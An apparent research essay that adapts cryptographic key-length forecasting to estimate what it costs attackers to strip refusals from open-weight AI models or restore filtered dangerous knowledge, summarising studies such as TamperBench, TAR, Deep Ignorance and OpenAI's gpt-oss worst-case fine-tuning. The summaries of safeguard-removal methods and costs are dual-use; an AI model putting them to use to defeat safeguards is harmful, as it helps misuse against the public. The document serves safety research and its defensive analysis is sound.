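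Schneier added that cryptographers call a system "broken" if any attack beats its claimed strength, even if nobody could carry out the attack in practice. NIST rates a 256-bit elliptic curve at 128 bits. Suppose a new method lowered that to 100. The attack would take 270 million times fewer steps, but hardware that performed them as fast as all the world's Bitcoin miners compute hashes would still need about 40 years to break one key. A drop of this size would be consistent with both the urgency and the reassurance in the official statements, but so would drops of several other sizes.

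If the rumours about elliptic curves are right, this may be the sudden break that Lenstra and Verheul admitted they could not usefully forecast. They also assumed that secret work runs years ahead of published work. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. For anyone whose messages the agency collects, *z* in Mosca's inequality, the time left before the encryption can be broken, may have reached zero some time ago.

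The discoveries also cast doubt on NIST's dates of 2030 and 2035, which it had confirmed only in October. On 3 December, NIST called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections, citing rapid advances in AI. Soghoian notes that NIST also promised a more aggressive timetable soon.

### Replacing the algorithm

Cryptographers use longer keys to offset a steady loss of strength, but they switch to a different cryptosystem after a sudden advance like Shor's algorithm. Switching works only if the replacement is sound, and researchers have had less time to find flaws in newer cryptosystems. SIKE, for example, was a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards. In a reply to Moody's 2024 announcement, John Mattsson of Ericsson recalled that Shamir thought nobody should deploy it for 20 years. In July 2022, NIST kept SIKE in its competition for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck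 and Thomas Decru published an attack that used a theorem from 1997 to recover a key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI has become good at finding attacks at a fortunate time, because the world is already changing its public-key algorithms. Designers can discard a weak candidate like HAWK before anyone depends on it, and new standards that survive AI-assisted attacks will deserve more confidence than their predecessors did. This is a good argument about future systems, but it is less reassuring about those already in use.

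Users can also combine an old algorithm with a new one in a *hybrid* system, which stays secure as long as either part does. A hybrid of an elliptic curve and a post-quantum algorithm would stay secure against a quantum computer. If the post-quantum part were broken, as SIKE was, the hybrid would stay secure as long as the curve did. Mattsson expected most industries to choose hybrids because NIST's 2035 deadline would force them to use the first implementations available, many of which had serious bugs. Mike Gardiner objected in the same discussion that the extra complexity would create exploitable bugs. Regenscheid clarified that hybrids could remain in use after 2035 if they included an approved post-quantum algorithm.

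Another preparation is *cryptographic agility*, which means building systems so that their owners can change algorithms quickly. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* advises organisations to keep pace with cryptography because it is developing faster than they are used to. Agility shortens migration time, which is *y* in Mosca's inequality. The NSA warns that the algorithms some devices use to check their own software may be impossible to update after purchase, so owners may have to replace the hardware.

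Neither a quick migration nor new hardware protects data that an attacker has already recorded, and the NSA states that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now. Hybrid encryption would protect a message sent in 2020 against an attack on just one of the encryption's two parts, but only if the sender was already using it then.

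## What does it cost today to get a dangerous capability from an open-weight model?

Getting a released model to stop refusing dangerous requests often costs tens of dollars or less. Giving it dangerous knowledge or skill that it lacks costs more, and nobody knows how much more. In one experiment, a small model still lacked such knowledge after an attack that used at most about $200 of computing. In another, a team simulating an attacker with at least $1 million failed to bring a larger model up to its developer's danger threshold. A projection for models has to start from figures like these, which are much rougher than Lenstra and Verheul's starting point, the well-studied work of finding a DES key.

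### Unwilling or unable

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. They can also limit its abilities by keeping dangerous material out of its training data or by trying to erase dangerous knowledge after training (*unlearning*). *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) treats refusals and limits on ability as separate safeguards, and each costs an attacker a different amount to undo. An inability claim concerns only what the model can do. A model without refusals may write a plan for breaking into a hospital network, but the plan may not work.

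Refusals are easy to remove from open-weight models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of these models with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), including five that other researchers had hardened. The researchers attacked each model in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack. They counted an attack only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. An automated grader then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. For every model, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74.

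The grader gives higher scores to specific, convincing answers, which can still be wrong. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on how much knowledge a model could lose, some models scored as very harmful even though they might no longer have been capable enough to help anyone. A high score therefore shows that an attacker has removed the refusals, but not what the model can do without them.

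### Compute to 50% risk

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and keep rewording a request until the model complies. Studies of these attacks usually report how often they succeed within a fixed number of attempts, even though one kind of attempt can take far more computing than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrowed a better measure from cryptography, the *work factor*, which is the effort an attacker must spend to break a system. Their version is the *compute to 50% risk*:

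C = the smallest C̄(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5

- λ is the number of attempts the attacker may make on each harmful request.
- R(λ) is the share of requests for which an attempt succeeds within that limit.
- C̄(λ) is the average number of arithmetic operations the attacker spends per request.

The attacker's allowed number of attempts increases by one at a time until half the requests have succeeded, and C is the average amount of computing spent per request by then. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure C in operations because that count does not depend on which chips the attacker uses or how efficiently they run. Multiplying C by the price of an operation gives the cost in dollars.

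The measurements cover ten models and three types of attack, with up to ten attempts per request. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, the most compute-intensive attack needed 20 trillion operations to reach 50% risk, and the least intensive needed 8 trillion. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 400 trillion and 23 trillion.

A cipher's security strength depends on the best known attack, and the same rule makes sense for open-weight models. Qwen3-4B never reached 50% risk under the attack that needed the most compute, so its compute to 50% risk for that attack is infinite, which means only that ten attempts were too few. The attack that needed the least compute reached 50% risk with 21 trillion operations. Extra safety training raised that to about 25 trillion, a gain of a quarter of a bit of security.

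These amounts of computing are tiny. A data-centre GPU working at a modest 10^14 operations a second, rented for $3.50 an hour, would perform 400 trillion operations in four seconds for less than half a cent. But the measure covers only the cost of making a model comply, not the cost of teaching it something it doesn't know, so it can't by itself support or refute a claim that a model lacks a capability.

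### Durability claims that failed

Several research groups have tried to make safeguards survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR, a method meant to erase weapons-related knowledge and keep it from coming back. The paper reports that TAR, tested against 28 simulated attackers, could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests. Before any attack, the model protected by TAR scored about 25% on a multiple-choice biology test with four options, no better than guessing. According to the original paper, two of three attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran the three attacks five times each with the same code, changing only the random seed, which affects details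 such as the order of the training examples. The best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. An attacker who can afford one run can usually afford five, so a single failed run is weak evidence about the circumvention cost.

Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues used standard training software or slightly different settings. An early version of TAR scored above 45% without any further training when they put the questions into the model's usual chat format, so the model already had the knowledge and the original test had not detected it. TAR also lowered the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 74% to 5% or less, so the apparent protection made the model much less useful to ordinary users.

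They also tested RepNoise, a method meant to stop a model from relearning harmful answers, and found that it too could fail when they changed only the random seed. They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard should resist, as makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 should withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so the rating is a small attacker budget of skill, tools and time.

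Later tests have mostly confirmed the problem. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker trains for longer. They applied six defences to four models and attacked each combination at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On one model, at the highest speed, the six defended versions ended almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability.

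Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers build these defences. Each of the fifteen defences they surveyed prepares the model for a limited attacker, such as one who makes only small changes to the weights or trains for only a few steps. But a real attacker sees the released weights before deciding how long to train.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers find that the best methods resist only several hundred training steps. Most of these methods modify a model after its main training. Attackers may find it much harder to teach a model something it never learned than to restore knowledge it once had.

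### Knowledge the model never learned

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before training, they filtered out text on biology that could help someone develop a weapon. A keyword search flagged 8% to 9% of the documents. The strictest filter removed all of them, while a milder version used a small language model to pick out harmless documents to keep in the last stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

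O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on questions about fairly harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer by looking only at the options. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

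Next, they attacked the filtered models by training them on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models substantially resisted this training throughout its roughly 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods.

The table shows the size of this attack in different units.

| Unit | Size of the attack | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
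| Training steps | about 10,000 | amount of text per step, size of the model |
| Tokens | 305 million | size of the model |
| Operations | 1.3 × 10^19 | hardware prices, data, labour |
| Rented computing | $120 to $200 | data, labour, failed attempts |
| Equipment | 42,500 dollar-days | data, labour, failed attempts |

The number of operations follows from a standard approximation. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to compute the model's prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights:

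6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 3.05 × 10^8 ≈ 1.3 × 10^19

The attack ran for 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. It would cost about $120 at $3.50 per GPU-hour, roughly the rate for Lu's factorisation, and about $200 at $6. If each GPU costs $30,000 to buy, the attack took about 42,500 dollar-days, roughly a thousandth of the 40 million dollar-days that Lenstra required for an adequate key.

Training steps are the most common unit in this field and probably the least useful. A step can cover a few examples or hundreds, and a step on a model with ten times as many parameters takes about ten times as much computing. Two defences that each "resist 1,000 steps" may have withstood very different attacks. Operations are a better basis for a projection because the number an attack needs doesn't change when hardware gets cheaper, though they measure only computing.

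The $200 attack failed, so $200 is not the cost of circumvention. A longer attack of the same type would cost more, but a different type might cost less. For example, O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could use a passage containing the answer when given one. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, blocked this, but no model withstood further training combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model, so this failure may matter less than it first appears.

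Computing may also be the smaller part of the cost. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can run 100 training steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. But the attacker also needs good training data. Other researchers spent over $200,000 on the documents and test questions used in this experiment. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and considerable expert time, to assemble suitable data. If so, data would cost at least fifty times as much as computing. *Open Technical Problems*, however, describes it as unclear whether getting the data is a real obstacle.

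The models were also small and weak by current standards, and the questions tested only knowledge. Someone who can answer questions about a laboratory technique may still be unable to carry it out. Filtering also doesn't always work so well. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data when training its open-weight model gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained without the reduction. OpenAI's lighter filter may have left enough material for the model to learn from.

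### The gpt-oss test

OpenAI assumed a far larger attacker budget when testing gpt-oss than O'Brien and colleagues used. Before the release of the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as possible (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, a good training system, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They do not report how much they spent.

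They first removed the model's refusals with one additional round of training and some minor changes to settings. The model then refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general abilities. Next, they trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for cybersecurity.

OpenAI compared the biology and cybersecurity versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. For biology, High means that the model could give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. The cybersecurity version scored below o3 on every test. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model failed completely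 unless it received hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to use the browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, because the original model never refused on those tests and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also tried giving the models more computing power when answering, for instance by letting many copies vote, but this gained little or nothing. The cheap part of the attack therefore produced much of the gain, and the expensive part added less than the budget might suggest.

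At $3.50 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys about 290,000 GPU-hours, which corresponds to roughly 360 million dollar-days of equipment, or nine times Lenstra's threshold. If nobody could reach High with gpt-oss for less than $1 million, the model would have been as safe as a good key by that standard. But one team's failure to reach High is weak evidence that nobody could, whereas a key-length estimate is based on decades of published attempts by many teams to find a better attack.

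Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. OpenAI gave this comparison considerable weight, because releasing a model adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally capable one. This argument differs from an inability claim, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases could each add only a little capability but together carry open models past the danger threshold. Wallace and colleagues also did not give the other three models the same dangerous training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them.

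*Open Technical Problems* says gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model its authors knew of whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. So for most open models, nobody outside the developer has even a rough lower bound on the cost of circumvention.

### Testing for later attackers

A safety case has to show why the failure of a developer's testers means that attackers will fail too. Once weights are released, those attackers include people with elicitation methods that do not exist yet. Wallace and colleagues specify an attacker budget but no protection lifetime, so they don't state how long their result should hold. OpenAI says developers should test the ways a malicious party could "feasibly" modify a model, but what is feasible changes from year to year.

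One way to allow for later methods is to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability altogether. Fine-tuning often restores a hidden ability very quickly, because the safeguard only covers up what the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues report that several earlier papers argue that resistance to many different kinds of tampering is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. Better elicitation can't draw out absent knowledge, so an attacker would have to supply it. This makes a claim of inability more durable, but the claim can still fail if better training methods or tools that look things up make that knowledge cheap to supply.

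Testers can also give themselves advantages that today's attackers lack. OpenAI's threshold for biology concerns novices, but its testers had the company's best training methods, private datasets and o3, a stronger model that helped them produce training material. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice has, and they treat the tests as a way to estimate an upper bound on the help a novice could get. O'Brien and colleagues also gave their simulated attacker an unusual advantage by training the model on the same document collection they had used to choose the filter's keywords, so the training text closely matched what the filter had removed.

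These advantages work like a security margin. If experts with $1 million fail today, a novice with $10,000 will probably fail too, and may keep failing for some years, depending on how fast the novice catches up. A test that gave testers only a novice's present resources would leave no margin, and its result could be out of date within months of release.

A tester can match the cheaper computing that an attacker will have in 2031 by spending more money now, but better data and tools are harder to anticipate. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was fairly small and had gaps, that their tools were basic, and that additional training on the text removed by OpenAI's filters might have made the model more capable. A later attacker could improve on all of these without any new discovery. A later attacker could also use methods that had not been invented when OpenAI ran its tests,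 which OpenAI could not have tested with any budget.

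## How fast does that cost fall after release?

The price of computing is the best-measured part of the decline. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more computing each year. Training methods seem to improve much faster, by a factor of 3 to 10 a year in many estimates, but those estimates are for the cost of training a new model. For fixed weights, researchers have measured the gains from individual techniques, some of them large, but have not established a yearly rate.

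### Computing per dollar

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divided the total peak computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers had paid for them. Computing power per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles about every 21 months. Epoch AI's older, widely quoted figure of 1.4 times a year implies a doubling time of about 25 months, and Lenstra and Verheul assumed 18 months.

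Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Computing per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Nvidia's GB300, first sold in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which also averages 49% a year.

An attacker who rents chips may see none of this for years. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices posted by 75 cloud providers, and the median fell only for the oldest group of chips. For chips released between 2020 and 2023, which include the widely used H100 and A100, it rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For the newest chips it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, although these do more work per hour and the mix of listings changed.

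Demand explains much of the rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* links a 40% increase in H100 rents to a surge in the use of AI coding tools and open models. Late in 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. Swings like these can cancel the hardware trend over two years, but only an enormous one could cancel a 37-fold improvement over nine years.

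When computing does get cheaper, it helps an attacker with old weights as much as anyone else.

### Training methods

Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this number falls to a third each year, halving about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this alongside two other estimates, which give halving times of six and seven and a half months. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which used the falling prices of running open models and excluded the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware.

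Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale of capability and found a sixfold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. The estimate at the high end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which took a series of capability levels and measured how fast the least computation used to reach each one fell as new models came out. The weighted average across levels was 60 times a year, but the median was 16.

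Estimates of this kind depend on very few AI models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Anson Ho, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year. Statistical models smooth out such unusual pairs but need other assumptions. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that dropping this assumption could make the rate as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess is that the training computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. That range corresponds to halving times from about two months to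 a year.

Some of the measured progress may come from building larger models rather than from new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older type of network it replaced. The Transformer was 6 times as efficient when both were trained with 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, but this is a very long extrapolation, since the largest experiments used about 10^18. If it is even roughly right, most of the measured progress came from the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data, two changes whose benefits grew as developers used more computation for training.

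A better network design published in 2029 doesn't help an attacker exploit weights released in 2026, because the old model's design and original training are already fixed. Someone else can use the new design to train a better model, and an attacker might then ignore the old weights. Applying a rate of 10 times a year to the circumvention cost would treat progress in building new models as progress in attacking old ones.

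Some of the measured progress in training methods carries over to fixed weights. Ho thinks much of that progress comes from better data, and an attacker can fine-tune an old model on data that didn't exist when its developer released it. Existing estimates don't isolate the fraction that carries over.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements to a finished model are hard to compare, because ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than ten on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them all into training computation. Their measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*:

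CEG = C′ / C

- C is the computation that developers used to train the model.
- C′ is the computation they would have needed to train a model that performs as well without the improvement as the original does with it.

If a new way of prompting makes a model perform like one trained with five times as much computation, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues estimated this gain for techniques from other researchers' papers. Most techniques gave a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, though some methods made the model far more expensive to run. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests and made each answer about ten times as expensive. Generating 100 solutions and letting a second model choose the best gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test, at about 200 times the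 running cost.

These figures apply only to particular tasks. One method for training models to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. Many of the estimates are also lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues often knew only that an improved small model had beaten some larger one.

### A model that learned to use a calculator

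GPT-J, an open-weight model with between 6 and 7 billion parameters, came out in June 2021. In February 2023, researchers at Meta published Toolformer, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of arithmetic, factual knowledge and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computation to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 20.

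The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original training computation. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so GPT-J's took about 1.6 × 10^22, and 0.1% of that is

1.6 × 10^22 × 0.001 = 1.6 × 10^19

This is slightly more than the 1.3 × 10^19 operations that O'Brien and colleagues used in their failed attack on filtered models, and it would cost about $150 to $250 at the same rental prices. Someone testing GPT-J's arithmetic in 2021 would have badly underestimated what a person could do with the same weights and a few hundred dollars of computing 20 months later.

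A 20-fold gain in 20 months is about sixfold a year, but this is a poor estimate of the general rate. The gain was largest on arithmetic because a calculator did the arithmetic. On general question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with only seven times as much computation. Researchers also tend to publish the methods that work and the tasks on which they succeed. A proper measurement would test one set of weights every year on the same tasks, using the best methods available at the time.

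### Newer measurements

The largest later improvement was reasoning training, in which a model learns to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared pairs of models in which one seemed to be a reasoning version of the other. On mathematics and science questions, the gain was around tenfold, with individual estimates from 1 to 100. For the Claude pair, the extra training and the longer answers contributed about equally. Developers don't disclose exactly how they build these models, so some pairs may differ in other ways. About a tenth of the tests showed no improvement.

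Other measurements keep the weights fixed and change the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and decides what it does next. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of a set of real software bugs with limited elicitation and 62.2% with better elicitation. If its developer had relied on the first test to claim that the model could fix fewer than half of these bugs, the second test would have disproved the claim.

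Starace also ran five models with three scaffolds each on general research tasks. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, or 14 points higher if runs that failed because of a software fault count as wrong answers. The basic scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The underestimate from a weak test may therefore not shrink as models improve.

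Open-weight models show similar effects. Changing the scaffold moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score on a programming test by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that brought a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters level with o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI, by combining many attempts at an answer. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its own scaffolds and let models produce more text, and the models it retested did significantly better (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

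### Higher scores and cheaper attacks

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much more a model can do, while the circumvention cost is the cost of reaching one fixed level of capability, so the two can change very differently. If no known method gets a dangerous capability out of a model, the cost is unknown and may be infinite. A new technique can then bring it down to a few hundred dollars. A halving time can't describe that change, just as it couldn't describe the effect of Shor's algorithm on RSA.

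For tasks a model can already do, researchers can measure the fall in cost directly. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used a public leaderboard that records the accuracy and price of each run. In the strongest cases, moving a model from a general scaffold to one designed for the task made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. Other models got worse or more expensive after a switch. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the choice of scaffold changed the amount of text a model processed per solved task up to 40-fold, while success rates differed by no more than 8 points.

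All of these studies compare methods available at about the same time, so they show how much worse a poor choice is than the best one, but not how fast the best one improves. Gundlach and colleagues state that their data can't show how scaffolds have improved. Ho lists only one yearly rate for improvements after the original training, a factor of 3 from Anthropic, which called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning.

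There are also reasons to expect the gains on any one model to run out. Davidson and colleagues note that many techniques work only on sufficiently large models. Goemans and colleagues note that longer reasoning did little for earlier models until developers trained them for it. A small model from 2026 might improve quickly for two years and then hardly at all. Exhaustive key search has no such limit, because every hardware improvement makes every remaining key cheaper to find.

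Goemans and colleagues think forecasts are most promising for gains from extra computation when a model is used, where researchers have begun to find regular trends. They consider gains from scaffolds harder to extrapolate. Once a scaffold's design is public, anyone can copy it, so an attacker can get the improvement without having to discover it.

### Expertise and training data

Attackers need engineers as well as computers, and AI models can now do some of the engineers' work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks would take a human expert. It originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, which means it grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts the recent growth at a factor of about 10 a year but predicts that it will slow down in 2026 or 2027.

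The length of the tasks AI agents can do is indirect evidence of how the price of expertise might fall. Suppose an attack needs four weeks of an engineer's time, or 160 hours, and the best agents can reliably do eight-hour jobs. The length of job they can do must grow by a factor of 20, which takes two and a half years at 3.3 times a year, or about 16 months at 10 times a year. Until then the attacker must hire an engineer or learn the skills, though agents could shorten the work. Afterwards, the attacker can pay to run a model instead, so the cost of labour may drop suddenly rather than at a smooth yearly rate.

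Evidence from real engineering supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, added very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later. The increase could have other causes, such as changes in the team or its projects. The factoring records of September 2026 are a closer parallel to an attack, because AI agents did much of the specialised programming.

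Strong models can also write training data for weaker ones. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a small model on detailed explanations from a larger one gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, for about 2.5% of the original training cost. This would help an attacker teach an old model general skills such as reasoning or using software, but it would help less with knowledge that the developer had filtered out, because the stronger model must have that knowledge and provide it. A closed model may refuse, and an attacker with a strong open model that has the knowledge would have little reason to teach it to a weaker one.

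Some data may never become cheap. Goemans and colleagues describe gains from restricted material that only a few actors hold, such as classified research or undisclosed software flaws. A developer could reasonably leave this material out of a claim about criminals, but not one about governments.

### What attackers can spend

A larger budget lets an attacker afford a higher circumvention cost but doesn't lower the cost itself. Budgets and prices can also change at very different rates. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion to $60 billion, a factor of 16, while computing per dollar rose by a factor of only 2.5, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months.

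These buyers are mostly technology companies, so their spending is a poor guide to what a criminal group can afford. Attackers spend according to what they hope to gain and what they can raise. Lenstra and Verheul's assumption that budgets double every ten years may be more accurate for an ordinary attacker, though it wasn't based on data about attackers either. As more organisations own large numbers of AI chips, more people will also be able to use computing they don't pay for.

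Epoch AI's 49% figure is adjusted for inflation, and the unadjusted figure is 45%. A forecaster who lets an attacker's budget grow with inflation should use 45%, because using 49% would count inflation twice.

### Can the rates be multiplied?

| Source of change | Best current estimate | Doubling time | Does it describe fixed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.49 times a year (1.36 to 1.66) | 21 months | Yes; measured on chips, applies to any attack |
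| Rent of chips from 2020 to 2023 | rose about 8% a year, 2024 to 2026 | none | Yes; applies to attackers who rent |
| Training methods | 10 times a year (2 to 50) | 4 months (2 to 12) | Borrowed from new models |
| One elicitation technique | often 5 to 30 times, once | no rate | Partly; measured on existing models, mostly harmless tasks |
| A better scaffold | up to 100 times cheaper, once | no rate | Yes; measured on harmless tasks |
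| All elicitation, per year | 3 times | 8 months | Informal estimate |
| Length of task AI can do | 3.3 to 10 times a year | 4 to 7 months | Borrowed from new models, which attackers can use |
| Attackers' budgets | unknown | unknown | Not measured; separate from cost |

Multiplying the yearly figures for chips, training methods, elicitation and task length would give the wrong answer even if every figure were right. The product, taking 10 for task length, is about 450, which would reduce the cost of a $1 million attack to about $2,200 after a year. The evidence does not support a fall that steep.

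An attacker pays for computing and labour separately, so savings on one do not reduce the other. If an attack needs $200 of computing and $20,000 of data and expert time, free computing would lower the total by only about 1%. Rates of decline can be multiplied only when they apply to the same item. Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation and better fine-tuning methods lower the number of operations, so these two rates can be multiplied to find how fast the computing cost falls.

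Some of the rates also count the same progress twice. Several estimates for training methods include part of the gain from reasoning training, which also appears under elicitation. Training data written by a stronger model could count as a better training method, better elicitation or cheaper expertise. Even within elicitation, Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much gain the techniques give when combined. On two mathematics tests, carefully cleaned training data gave a gain of more than 67, and adding a vote among many answers raised it to more than 2,000. Combining two techniques that correct the same mistakes would add much less.

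The rates can also influence each other. Better AI products increased demand for chips and raised chip rental prices, which partly offset an attacker's savings. But as AI agents become better engineers, they can design scaffolds, prepare data and improve fine-tuning methods. Elicitation and training methods could then improve faster than expected in the same years that the cost of expertise falls faster than expected. A security margin calculated as if the forecast errors were independent would probably be too small, because the calculation would assume that a surprise in one rate is often offset by a surprise in another.

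## What would the equivalent projection be for an open-weight model?

Lenstra and Verheul's calculation produces a key length. The equivalent for an open-weight model would produce the minimum cost of circumvention on release day that keeps a dangerous capability out of an attacker's reach until a given year. Keeping the capability from an attacker with $10,000 for three years requires a release-day cost of about $27,000 if only computing gets cheaper, or about $740,000 if attack methods also become three times as efficient every year.

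The nearest published attempt is *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about safeguards for open-weight models that could help someone misuse biology. Its rule assumes a fixed budget and one overall rate of decline. The extensions below to growing budgets, several kinds of cost and a range of attackers have no published source, and they can be no more accurate than the rates they use.

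### The rule

The circumvention cost on release day must exceed the attacker's budget by enough to absorb everything that happens during the protection lifetime:

C₀ > B × (d × g)^T

- C₀ is the circumvention cost on release day.
- B is the attacker's budget on release day.
- d is the factor by which the circumvention cost falls each year.
- g is the factor by which the attacker's budget grows each year.
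- T is the protection lifetime in years.

The essay leaves out g and uses two values of d. The lower, 1.4, is Epoch AI's older estimate of the yearly growth in computing per dollar. The higher, 4.2, multiplies that by 3 to account for better algorithms. The factor of 3 applies to training new models, but Anthropic's informal estimate for elicitation is also 3, so 4.2 is a reasonable illustration of rapid improvement in attack methods.

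Most of the terms have a counterpart in Lenstra and Verheul's formulas.

| Lenstra–Verheul term | Default | Open-weight counterpart | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final year, y | the user's choice | release year plus T | the developer's choice |
| Work of breaking DES, trusted until 1982 | 500,000 Mips Years | attacker's budget, B | for example $10,000 |
| Doubling time of computing power, m | 18 months | hardware part of d | 25 months at 1.4 a year |
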